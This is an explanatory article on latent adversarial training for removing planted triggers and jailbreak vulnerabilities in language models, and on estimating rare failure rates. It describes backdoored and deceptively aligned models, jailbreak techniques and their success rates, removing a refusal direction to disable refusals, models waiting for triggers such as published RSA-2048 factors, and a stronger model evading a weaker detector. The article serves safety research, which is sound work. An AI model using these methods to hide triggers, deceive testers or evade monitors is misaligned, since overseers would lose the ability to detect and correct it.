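latent space: minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

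A latent training step runs as follows.

1. Run the input through the network up to the chosen layer, which gives f(x).
2. Use projected gradient descent to search for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss the most.
3. Continue from f(x) + δ to the output.
4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights of the whole network to lower the loss.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the method for comparison and describes a typical set-up for a language model. The adversary changes the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24, taking 16 search steps and keeping the changes within a size limit of 6.0. The training runs for 500 steps.

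A small example shows how this can disable an unknown trigger. Suppose one unit h equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves whenever 5h − 2 is positive. Every input without the trigger gives −2, so the model behaves well. Training on these inputs never changes the weight of 5, because that weight has no effect on the output while h is 0. But if the adversary may raise h by up to 1, it can raise the output to 3, and the model misbehaves. If training fixes this by reducing the weight to below 2, the real trigger stops working too.

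With a limit of 0.5, however, the adversary gets 0.5, which still counts as a failure, but reducing the weight to 3 brings this down to −0.5. The real trigger then gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the model still misbehaves. Developers who don't know the trigger can't tell how far it moves the activations, so they don't know whether their limit is large enough.

Developers also need to limit how much the adversary can change. Jermyn points out that an adversary with access to the final layer could make any language model say "kill" by pushing the activations towards that word. He suggests keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. If the adversary always succeeds, the limits are too loose. Developers could start with tight limits and relax them as the model improves.

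### Unfamiliar attacks and planted triggers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether the method helps against failures that developers haven't found. They altered activations during training to prepare the model for unfamiliar inputs, not to stop an attacker who can alter activations.

In their image experiment, the researchers planted eight triggers in a ResNet-50 by altering its training data. Four were small patches added to a picture, and four were natural features already in some pictures. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label. They then trained the network on clean images for one pass through the ImageNet training set, using adversarial input changes, adversarial latent changes, or random latent changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. They tested it on the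 triggers and on 18 held-out attacks from the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues ran each method with several limits on perturbation size and tested it at several points in training. They plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack or with a trigger. The points that no other point beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and a larger area under it gives developers better trade-offs to choose from. Latent training improved this area more than input-space training did, by 68% for both the held-out attacks and the patch triggers and by 1.5% for the natural-feature triggers. These percentages compare areas, so they aren't percentage-point gains in accuracy.

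The small gain on natural features suggests that the method may help little with unanticipated failures. The network may already use natural features to recognise objects, whereas a patch is foreign to the picture. It may therefore be harder to train the network to ignore a natural feature without losing useful information, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The gains were also small in text classification. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and planted eight mislabelled examples, each repeated 250 times. For text, "input-space" training meant perturbing the embeddings. Latent training improved the area by 1.1% more than input-space training on handwritten attacks from the Redwood project, and by 1.0% more on the planted examples. It did better mainly at settings that balanced ordinary and robust performance, and did not do better at every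 setting.

Part of this small advantage may come from choosing the layer after seeing the results. The researchers tried different layers and looked for high clean and robust performance. For the text classifier, they compared layers using the same experiment as the main result, and layer 3 of 24 did best. Developers preparing for unknown failures have no such test for choosing a layer, and training on embeddings doesn't involve this choice.

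The researchers also trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model, on a mixture of desirable text, undesirable text and eight planted triggers. Each trigger was a keyword followed by a nonsense sentence. They then trained the model further on desirable text alone, to see whether it would forget the rest. They did this with two datasets:

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Forgetting the triggers |
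|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | no clear difference | latent training better |
| BeaverTails | latent training better | embedding training better |

The triggers were identical in both experiments, so which method worked better depended on the other text used in training. Someone who didn't know the triggers could not have tested the methods on them to choose between the two.

### When training made things worse

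In the ResNet-50 experiment, most versions trained on input-space changes were less robust to the held-out attacks than the original network. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found that such training improved robustness to their attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because a few of their own versions improved too. They also trained an existing network for less time, which may partly explain the difference.

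In Llama-2-7b-chat, further training under some settings strengthened the planted triggers, although the training never included them. This happened with adversarial changes to embeddings or latents, but also with random changes to latents, so the adversary can't be the whole explanation. The effect also depended on when training stopped, so developers who checked only the final model could miss it. They could run the check only if they already knew the trigger.

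These cases resemble the *Sleeper Agents* result, in which adversarial training failed to remove a triggered behaviour and made it harder to notice. A model trained with internal perturbations therefore still needs to be tested on failures that the training didn't use.

### Searching for a particular kind of failure

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which only tries to make the correct output less likely. A targeted adversary tries to produce a particular bad output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a harmful answer ỹ for each prompt and had it solve:

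min over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The model then learns to give a refusal y despite the change. The adversary alters only the activations for the prompt, because the harmful answer and the refusal contain different words. The researchers got better results from changing several layers, each with its own limit on the size of the change, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary conversations or penalised changes in its ordinary answers.

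The table shows how often six attacks succeeded against Llama3-8B-instruct. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with changes to both the embeddings and the deeper layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
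| Starting the answer for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training included none of these text attacks, so the protection carried over to attacks the model hadn't seen. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from perturbing the deeper layers and how much from perturbing the embeddings. The researchers separated the two effects on the older Llama2-7B-chat, where adding the deeper perturbations gave the best average robustness. Training with them also took about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes found by token search.

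The training reduced Llama3-8B's general ability modestly. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. However, the researchers found ways around the training by hand, such as presenting a dangerous request as a history question for school. Untargeted latent training did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks but much worse against others.

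### Removing a trigger without knowing it

Sheshadri and colleagues also used the targeted method on five language models with planted triggers. Each model gave harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared in the prompt. The researchers trained the models to prefer harmless answers, using examples of harmful text from a separate dataset. The training included neither the keywords nor the harmful answers they produced. A reward model then scored the models' answers, giving safer answers higher scores.

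Ordinary preference training left most of the harmful behaviour in place and made the trigger stronger in one model. Latent training helped much more. In one case, the score with the trigger rose from −10.1 to −4.3 after ordinary training and to 2.5 after latent training. In the least successful case, it rose from −4.6 to −4.3 after ordinary training and to 0.0 after latent training.

Latent training didn't always remove the trigger's effect completely. The model that scored 0.0 with its trigger scored 3.9 without it, so the keyword still made its answers considerably worse. Giving the adversary approximate reconstructions of the keywords raised the triggered score only to 0.7.

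The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than their suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They didn't know the trigger, but they knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and had examples of it. The models had fewer than ten billion parameters, responded to simple keywords, and hadn't learned to reason about deceiving their developers. If a model's hidden behaviour were subtle sabotage of computer code, perturbations chosen to produce openly harmful answers might never activate it.

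### Whether the behaviour is gone or only harder to reach

A model may pass these tests because it has lost the ability to misbehave, or because that ability is harder to activate. Sheshadri and colleagues investigated this by trying to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They then retrained the models on just two examples of the forgotten material, repeated up to 20 times, to see how much knowledge came back.

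One model originally scored 62.5% on the biology test, where guessing gives 25%. Ordinary unlearning reduced its score to 37.4%, but the brief retraining raised it to 63.0%. Unlearning with latent changes reduced the score to 26.9%, but retraining raised it to 55.4%. Averaged over the methods and subjects, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without latent changes and 59.9% with them.

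Two examples can't contain that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model, even after latent training. The researchers therefore say that their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how the training affects refusals. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with a version trained on embedding changes and one trained on changes at layer 4. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for 100 harmless instructions from those for 100 harmful ones, which gave a direction in the latent space associated with refusal. They then removed the part of the model's activations along this direction at every layer and gave the model 520 harmful requests.

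The embedding-trained model still refused 38.08% of them, compared with 20.38% for the original model and 16.92% for the latent-trained model. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the latent-trained model was clearly easier to disable than the embedding-trained one. The latent-trained model resisted better when the researchers used a direction taken from one of the other models.

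Latent training appears to have concentrated refusal instead of spreading it through the network, so removing a single direction disabled more of it. In the latent-trained model, the top two components explained about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with about 54% and 49% in the other two models.

This attack requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of a chat service don't have but anyone who downloads an open model does. It also fell outside the changes used in training, which were limited in size and made at only one layer. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of latent training, so the targeted version might behave differently.

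### Training on traits instead of harmful requests

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely damage a model's usefulness. It proposes training on abstract traits instead of harmful behaviours, and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. Sheshadri and colleagues measured much less damage from latent adversarial training, so the amount probably depends a good deal on the settings.

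*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the targeted method to statements from a personality questionnaire. The adversary changes the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to keep giving the desirable response. If this training carried over to harmful requests, developers wouldn't need to list every one. They would still have to decide which traits are undesirable, and a rare failure might be unrelated to any of them.

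*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training, partly by not updating all of the model's parameters. It reports a better balance between robustness and computation. Faster searches let developers try more layers and perturbation limits, but developers still need another way to determine which ones match the failures they haven't seen.

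### States that no input produces

Some altered activations correspond to no possible input. Casper and colleagues think this gives the method its potential, since the adversary can reach states that no search over inputs would find. It also makes the results hard to interpret. If an adversary makes a model misbehave by changing its activations, there may be no input that would have the same effect. Even if the adversary fails, a real input may still cause misbehaviour by producing a state that the search missed or that lies outside the permitted changes.

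Casper and colleagues tried to keep the altered states realistic by keeping every activation within the range found in the current batch. This rules out extreme values but not impossible combinations of normal ones. They also tried scaling the changes to each unit's usual variation, which made no clear difference. They say the size of a latent change is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

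Changing the model's internal state may also change which answer is correct. Suppose the adversary changes the activations for a dangerous request until they match those for a harmless one. Training still rewards a refusal, so the model may learn to refuse the harmless request too. Mądry's box around an image avoids this problem as long as the permitted changes are too small to alter the correct label, but people can't check what activations mean by looking at them.

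Training could also make a trigger harder for the adversary to reach while leaving it working. In the earlier example, suppose the trigger raises the unit to 10 instead of 1 and the weight is 0.5. An adversary limited to a change of 1 gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the model passes, but the real trigger gives 5 − 2 = 3. A commenter on Jermyn's post raised a similar worry, that training might favour models with scrambled internal workings. Casper replied that a model could cause this only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That reply answers the worry about deliberate hiding, but the training objective doesn't distinguish between a model with no trigger and one whose trigger is out of the adversary's reach.

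Jermyn is more worried about models that already deceive their developers. He suspects that early deception would consist of a part that detects training and a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the adversary could find the switch. A more capable model might hide it. He therefore recommends using the method from the beginning of training, and thinks it can't make a model safe once robust deception has developed.

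An adversary that activates a hidden behaviour still needs a failure detector to recognise it. In the targeted experiments, harmful answers chosen by the researchers served as the detector during training, and an automated grader did so in the tests. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the grader by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed, so their published success rates may be too high. A detector that missed real failures would be more dangerous, because the adversary could activate a hidden behaviour and training would leave it in place.

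## Estimating the failures that the search did not find

When a search stops finding failures, developers still don't know how often the model will fail in use. They can estimate an upper limit on that rate by testing the model on random inputs. If each input causes a failure with probability p, then n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so if all n inputs pass, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For a million inputs, the limit is about three in a million.

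This limit applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from, and only if the developers have not already used those inputs to train or choose the model. An unsuccessful search gives no such limit, because an adversary doesn't draw its inputs from that distribution. If developers run a randomised search 100 times from scratch and it never succeeds, they can conclude that another run would succeed at most about 3% of the time, but users may still send inputs that this search would never produce.

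The limit is also weak at the scale of deployment. If one input in ten million causes a failure, a million random training inputs have only about a 9.5% chance of including one that does. A billion deployment inputs will include about 100. If a test on a million inputs finds no failures, that result is still compatible with up to 3,000 failures in that deployment.

Developers need a test with no failures that is three times as large as the deployment to show that they should expect less than one failure in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. A single day's use would therefore require about 7.5 billion test inputs.

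Physical tests are even less practical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that decides one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same rule, the company would need about 300 million accident-free miles to show that the car is worth deploying.

### When deployment differs from the test

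Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution, D(x) its probability in deployment, and fail(x) the probability that the model fails on it. The density ratio D(x)/P(x) is how many times likelier the input is in deployment. If this ratio is never greater than k, then:

deployment failure rate = Σ D(x) fail(x) ≤ k × Σ P(x) fail(x) = k × test failure rate

With k = 100,000, a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ in the test distribution can rise to at most 10⁻³ in deployment. It reaches that limit only if the failing inputs become 100,000 times more likely, which is what a hostile user would try to cause.

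Developers seldom know the test failure rate exactly, so they have to multiply its upper bound by k. After n tests without a failure, that bound is about 3/n, so the deployment failure rate is at most about 3k/n. If k is 100,000, a system could pass a million tests and still fail on up to about 30% of deployment inputs.

For text, k can become large even if each token is only slightly more likely than before, because the ratios multiply. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely in deployment, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

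There is no bound if deployment includes inputs that have probability zero under the test distribution. In CoinRun, a test on any number of levels with the coin in its usual place would not have shown that the agent ignored the coin. Developers can protect themselves by widening the test distribution, but they have to think of the relevant change first. If they take 1% of their test levels from a distribution with the coin in random places, then k is at most 100 for a deployment made up entirely of such levels.

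### Testing where failures are likely

Random testing wastes most of its effort on inputs that the model handles easily. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution Q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference:

failure rate under P = average over x from Q of [ P(x)/Q(x) × fail(x) ]

Suppose a driving system fails only in fog. One scene in 10,000 is foggy, and the system fails in one foggy scene in 1,000, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁷. Random testing would find about one failure in every ten million scenes. If the developers instead make half of their test scenes foggy, 10,000 scenes should include about five failures. Foggy scenes are 5,000 times as common in this test as on the road, so the developers multiply each failure by 1/5,000. The estimate is then 5 × (1/5,000) / 10,000, which equals the true rate of 10⁻⁷.

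The correction works only if Q gives some probability to every input that can cause a failure. Even then, the estimate is correct only on average, and a single estimate can be badly wrong if Q makes some failures too rare. Suppose that the system also fails in one clear scene in ten million, which doubles the true rate. Only about one in 2,000 tests with 5,000 clear scenes would include such a failure, and those tests would give an estimate around 2 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times too high. Almost all the others would give an estimate near 10⁻⁷, half the true rate.

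Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind chose the test inputs using a learned failure predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the predictor, without additional test runs, on failures from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often.

They tried the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until it failed.

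To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions at random and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They would keep a start with a predicted risk of 1% one time in ten, and one with a risk of 0.01% one time in 100. If the predictions are right, the square root gives the least variable estimate, because chance also affects what happens after the start. The estimate is no worse if the predictions are all too high by the same factor.

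| Task | Random testing, episodes | With the predictor, episodes | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures in the table are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimation gained much less than search because one weakness is enough to find a failure, but an accurate estimate of the rate has to account for all the common weaknesses.

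The humanoid agent had trained for 300,000 episodes. Testing it at random for as many episodes would have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. In random tests, 36 of them never failed, so the tests couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version that was over three times as reliable.

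They also looked for failures by replaying the starting conditions from which the agent had failed in training. One humanoid agent no longer failed from any of these, but it still failed from others. Success on previously failed cases is therefore poor evidence that the failure rate is low.

The predictor has a related weakness, since it relies on the final agent failing in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. Adversarial training could make this untrue by removing the failures that earlier versions had. However, the predictor still worked on the driving agent, which had gone through a form of adversarial training. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

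### Forecasting from the worst queries

Tests can give information about risk even when they produce no failures. A language model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of compliance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each query in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast the risk in a larger deployment.

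Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests that for many distributions −log(−log Q(n)) grows linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4 in size, or to two thirds of its previous value. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, Q(10,000) will be about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and Q(100,000) about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A test on 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly show no failure, yet the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

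The forecasts also cover the risk that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful, which can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, this risk is about 63%.

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they computed from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

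Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of extending the top ten. The simpler method's errors matter more for safety because they are more often underestimates, which could persuade developers to release a dangerous model.

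Defining failure as the output of one particular sentence is narrow, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a key word. The highest elicitation probabilities often, but not always, followed the expected line. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

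They also applied the method to power-seeking and other misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and measured the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions under each prompt. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. On the harder questions, where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.14.

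These results support forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, but real use is far larger. The forecast also depends on only ten values, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

More importantly, the test and deployment queries in these experiments came from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that users find new applications. If a failure depends on a trigger that no test query contains, the ten highest values cannot be used to predict it. In the WildChat experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which shows that the problem can arise with ordinary users too.

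### Rare answers to a single prompt

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when an elicitation probability is very small. Two recent methods use less by concentrating on answers that are likely to become failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail more often. They sample answers from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This is importance sampling over answers instead of inputs. The copy may learn one way of failing and miss the others, which would make the estimate too low, as in the example with clear scenes. The training therefore penalises departures from the original model, and increases the penalty when a few answers begin to account for most of the total weight.

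They tested the method on over 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In the setting where they could best check the results, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, after accounting for training the copy. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small and old language model, 95% of the estimates for such events typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Estimates this rough would still distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

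The events were simple, such as the appearance of certain tokens, because the researchers needed to know the true probabilities. The training doesn't require examples of the failure, but it does require a smooth score that leads the copy towards failing. Such a score may be hard to write for an agent's misconduct over a long task.

Liu and colleagues generate many answers at once, without training a second model. Their method periodically copies the answers that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others. Suppose that 100 partly written stories each have a weight of 0.01, and that two appear to be turning toxic, judging by the model's internal activations. The method resamples both groups to 50 stories each. The 50 suspicious stories now have a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each, and the others 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the suspicious stories end up toxic and none of the others do,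 the estimated probability of a toxic story is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the stories, although poor grouping makes it more variable. Developers can also reuse the finished answers if they later change their definition of failure, because all the text comes from the original model.

### Estimating without a failing input

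All these sampling methods must eventually produce a failure or something close to one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that never needs a failing input. They call the general problem low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's output has some property on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, even if random sampling would never show it.

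Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal digits, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest score as the next token. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, and chose 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, which would usually include no example of the event.

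Two of the methods use importance sampling. One computes how much each input token raises the target's score and samples the tokens that raise it more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scores highly, so it can detect combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. The better of the two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activation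 vectors.

Suppose the event requires an unusual value in each part, and each value occurs on one input in 1,000. The sample will include about 66 inputs with each value but probably none with both. Combining the parts gives 4.3 billion artificial examples, of which about 4,300 have both values, so the estimated probability is one in a million. That estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but the true probability is zero if the model never produces the two values together.

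Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the simpler extrapolation method. That method was hardly better than always giving the same estimate. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that treats tokens separately worked better in the smaller models and the random walk worked better in the larger ones, probably because the larger models' behaviour depended more on combinations of tokens.

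### Training the model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because it could lead to new ways of training. If an estimate depends smoothly on the model's weights, developers can use gradient descent to reduce it. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, so adversarial training is a special case of minimising an estimated failure probability. With activation extrapolation, developers can reduce the estimate without a failing input to train on. Latent adversarial training also avoids searching for an input, but it looks for a single harmful change to the activations instead of estimating how often failures occur.

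Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 to show how we can estimate the probability of a failure that a search cannot find. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 value of its input, and one particular value would be catastrophic. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen value, so an adversary would not find the failure and adversarial training could not correct it. But the function's outputs look random, so we can estimate that a random input gives the catastrophic value with probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

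A similar calculation could apply inside a network. The Alignment Research Center describes a detector that counts an action as catastrophic only if 20 features are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Random testing would almost certainly never produce such a case, but developers could estimate its probability by measuring how often each feature is active on ordinary inputs.

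Assuming independence can also give a completely wrong answer. In another of the organisation's examples, one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't keep the information about how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as separate coin tosses and gives a 50% probability that they agree. Training on a flawed estimate could make matters worse, because gradient descent may lower the estimate by making its assumptions less accurate, without making failures rarer.

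### A different measure and a different winner

The ranking of these methods depends partly on how researchers score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a loss based on the ratio of the true probability r to the estimate s:

loss = r/s − ln(r/s) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often gave zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Developers estimating a real risk couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't know the true probability.

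In a 2026 follow-up, Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

loss = ∫ from r to s of (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and at higher values the underestimate receives a larger one. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

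They also introduce GA-AMLS, which estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with activations like those from ordinary inputs and measures how far the target token's score is behind the highest score. It keeps the activations that come closest, copies them, and varies the copies without letting the target token's score fall further behind. It repeats this until the target token has the highest score. If a tenth of the activations survive each stage and there are nine stages, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

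At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. The importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimates fell to zero. The earlier success of these methods may therefore be partly due to the fitted adjustment.

When the loss penalised underestimates more heavily (α = 2), quadratic logit decomposition did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Developers might prefer overestimates when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but perhaps not when deciding which of many alarms to investigate. However, an estimator that always gave high values would also avoid underestimates, so a good score under this loss doesn't by itself show that a method can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

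GA-AMLS depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The method can also reach activations that no real input produces. The reference values are uncertain too, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a diagnostic, not as a safety certificate, and tested it only on the same small models and single-token events.

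The Alignment Research Center said in 2024 that its own approach had not yet beaten importance sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, Wilson Wu and colleagues have since estimated the outputs of wide, randomly initialised networks, including some rare events, more efficiently than random sampling can, in a 2026 study. Those networks are untrained, so they lack the learned structure that makes a trained model's failures hard to predict.

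### What the estimate would have to cover

Calculating the exact probability of a rare failure is infeasible in general. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a model that fails whenever its input satisfies a long logical formula. If the formula has 100 conditions and a random input meets each with probability 7/8, treating the conditions as independent gives an estimated failure probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate is reasonable for a formula chosen at random, but it could be far too low if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it.

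The organisation therefore hopes to build the estimate alongside the model, using the same information that training uses to shape the model. It thinks the estimate only has to be precise enough to separate an honest model, which is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, from a deceptively aligned one that sometimes mistakes a test for real use.

Even a perfect estimation method would need a suitable distribution of inputs. Developers could add noise to the training inputs until every possible input has a nonzero probability, but most of the resulting inputs would be nonsense, and realistic dangerous ones could be so rare that the density ratio would make the bound useless. They could instead use a red team's procedure for generating attacks as the distribution and estimate its chance of success, even if it has never succeeded. These inputs would be more realistic, but they would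 still reflect what the red team could think of.

The estimate also needs a detector that can automatically check outputs for failures. Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model with advantages such as more time and the ability to question the stronger model and run experiments. The detector can miss some catastrophes, as long as it has at least a small chance of catching each one. If the stronger model can identify a harmful action that the detector can never recognise, it can take that action while the estimated probability stays at zero.

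False alarms can also hide the difference between a deceptive model and an honest one. Suppose a deceptive model makes a revealing mistake once in a billion test inputs, while the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a million. The estimated rates for a deceptive and an honest model would then be about 1.001 and 1 in a million, too close for any of the methods above to separate. Wu and Hilton therefore recommend a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. But such a definition excludes lesser harms, which developers would have to estimate separately.

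The hardest failures to estimate come from inputs that the model expects but the testers do not. A model might predict a future event and plan to misbehave when it happens, or wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048. An estimate of the failure rate based on random numbers could be perfectly accurate and give no cause for concern. Once somebody published the factors, they would become a common input, and the density ratio would be far too large for a useful bound.

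The Alignment Research Center proposes that the estimate use any information the model has about the inputs it will meet. If the model predicts that the puzzle will be solved, the test distribution should give that event a realistic probability. This requires a reliable way to extract the information, even from a model disposed to conceal it, which the organisation treats as a separate research problem that it has not solved.
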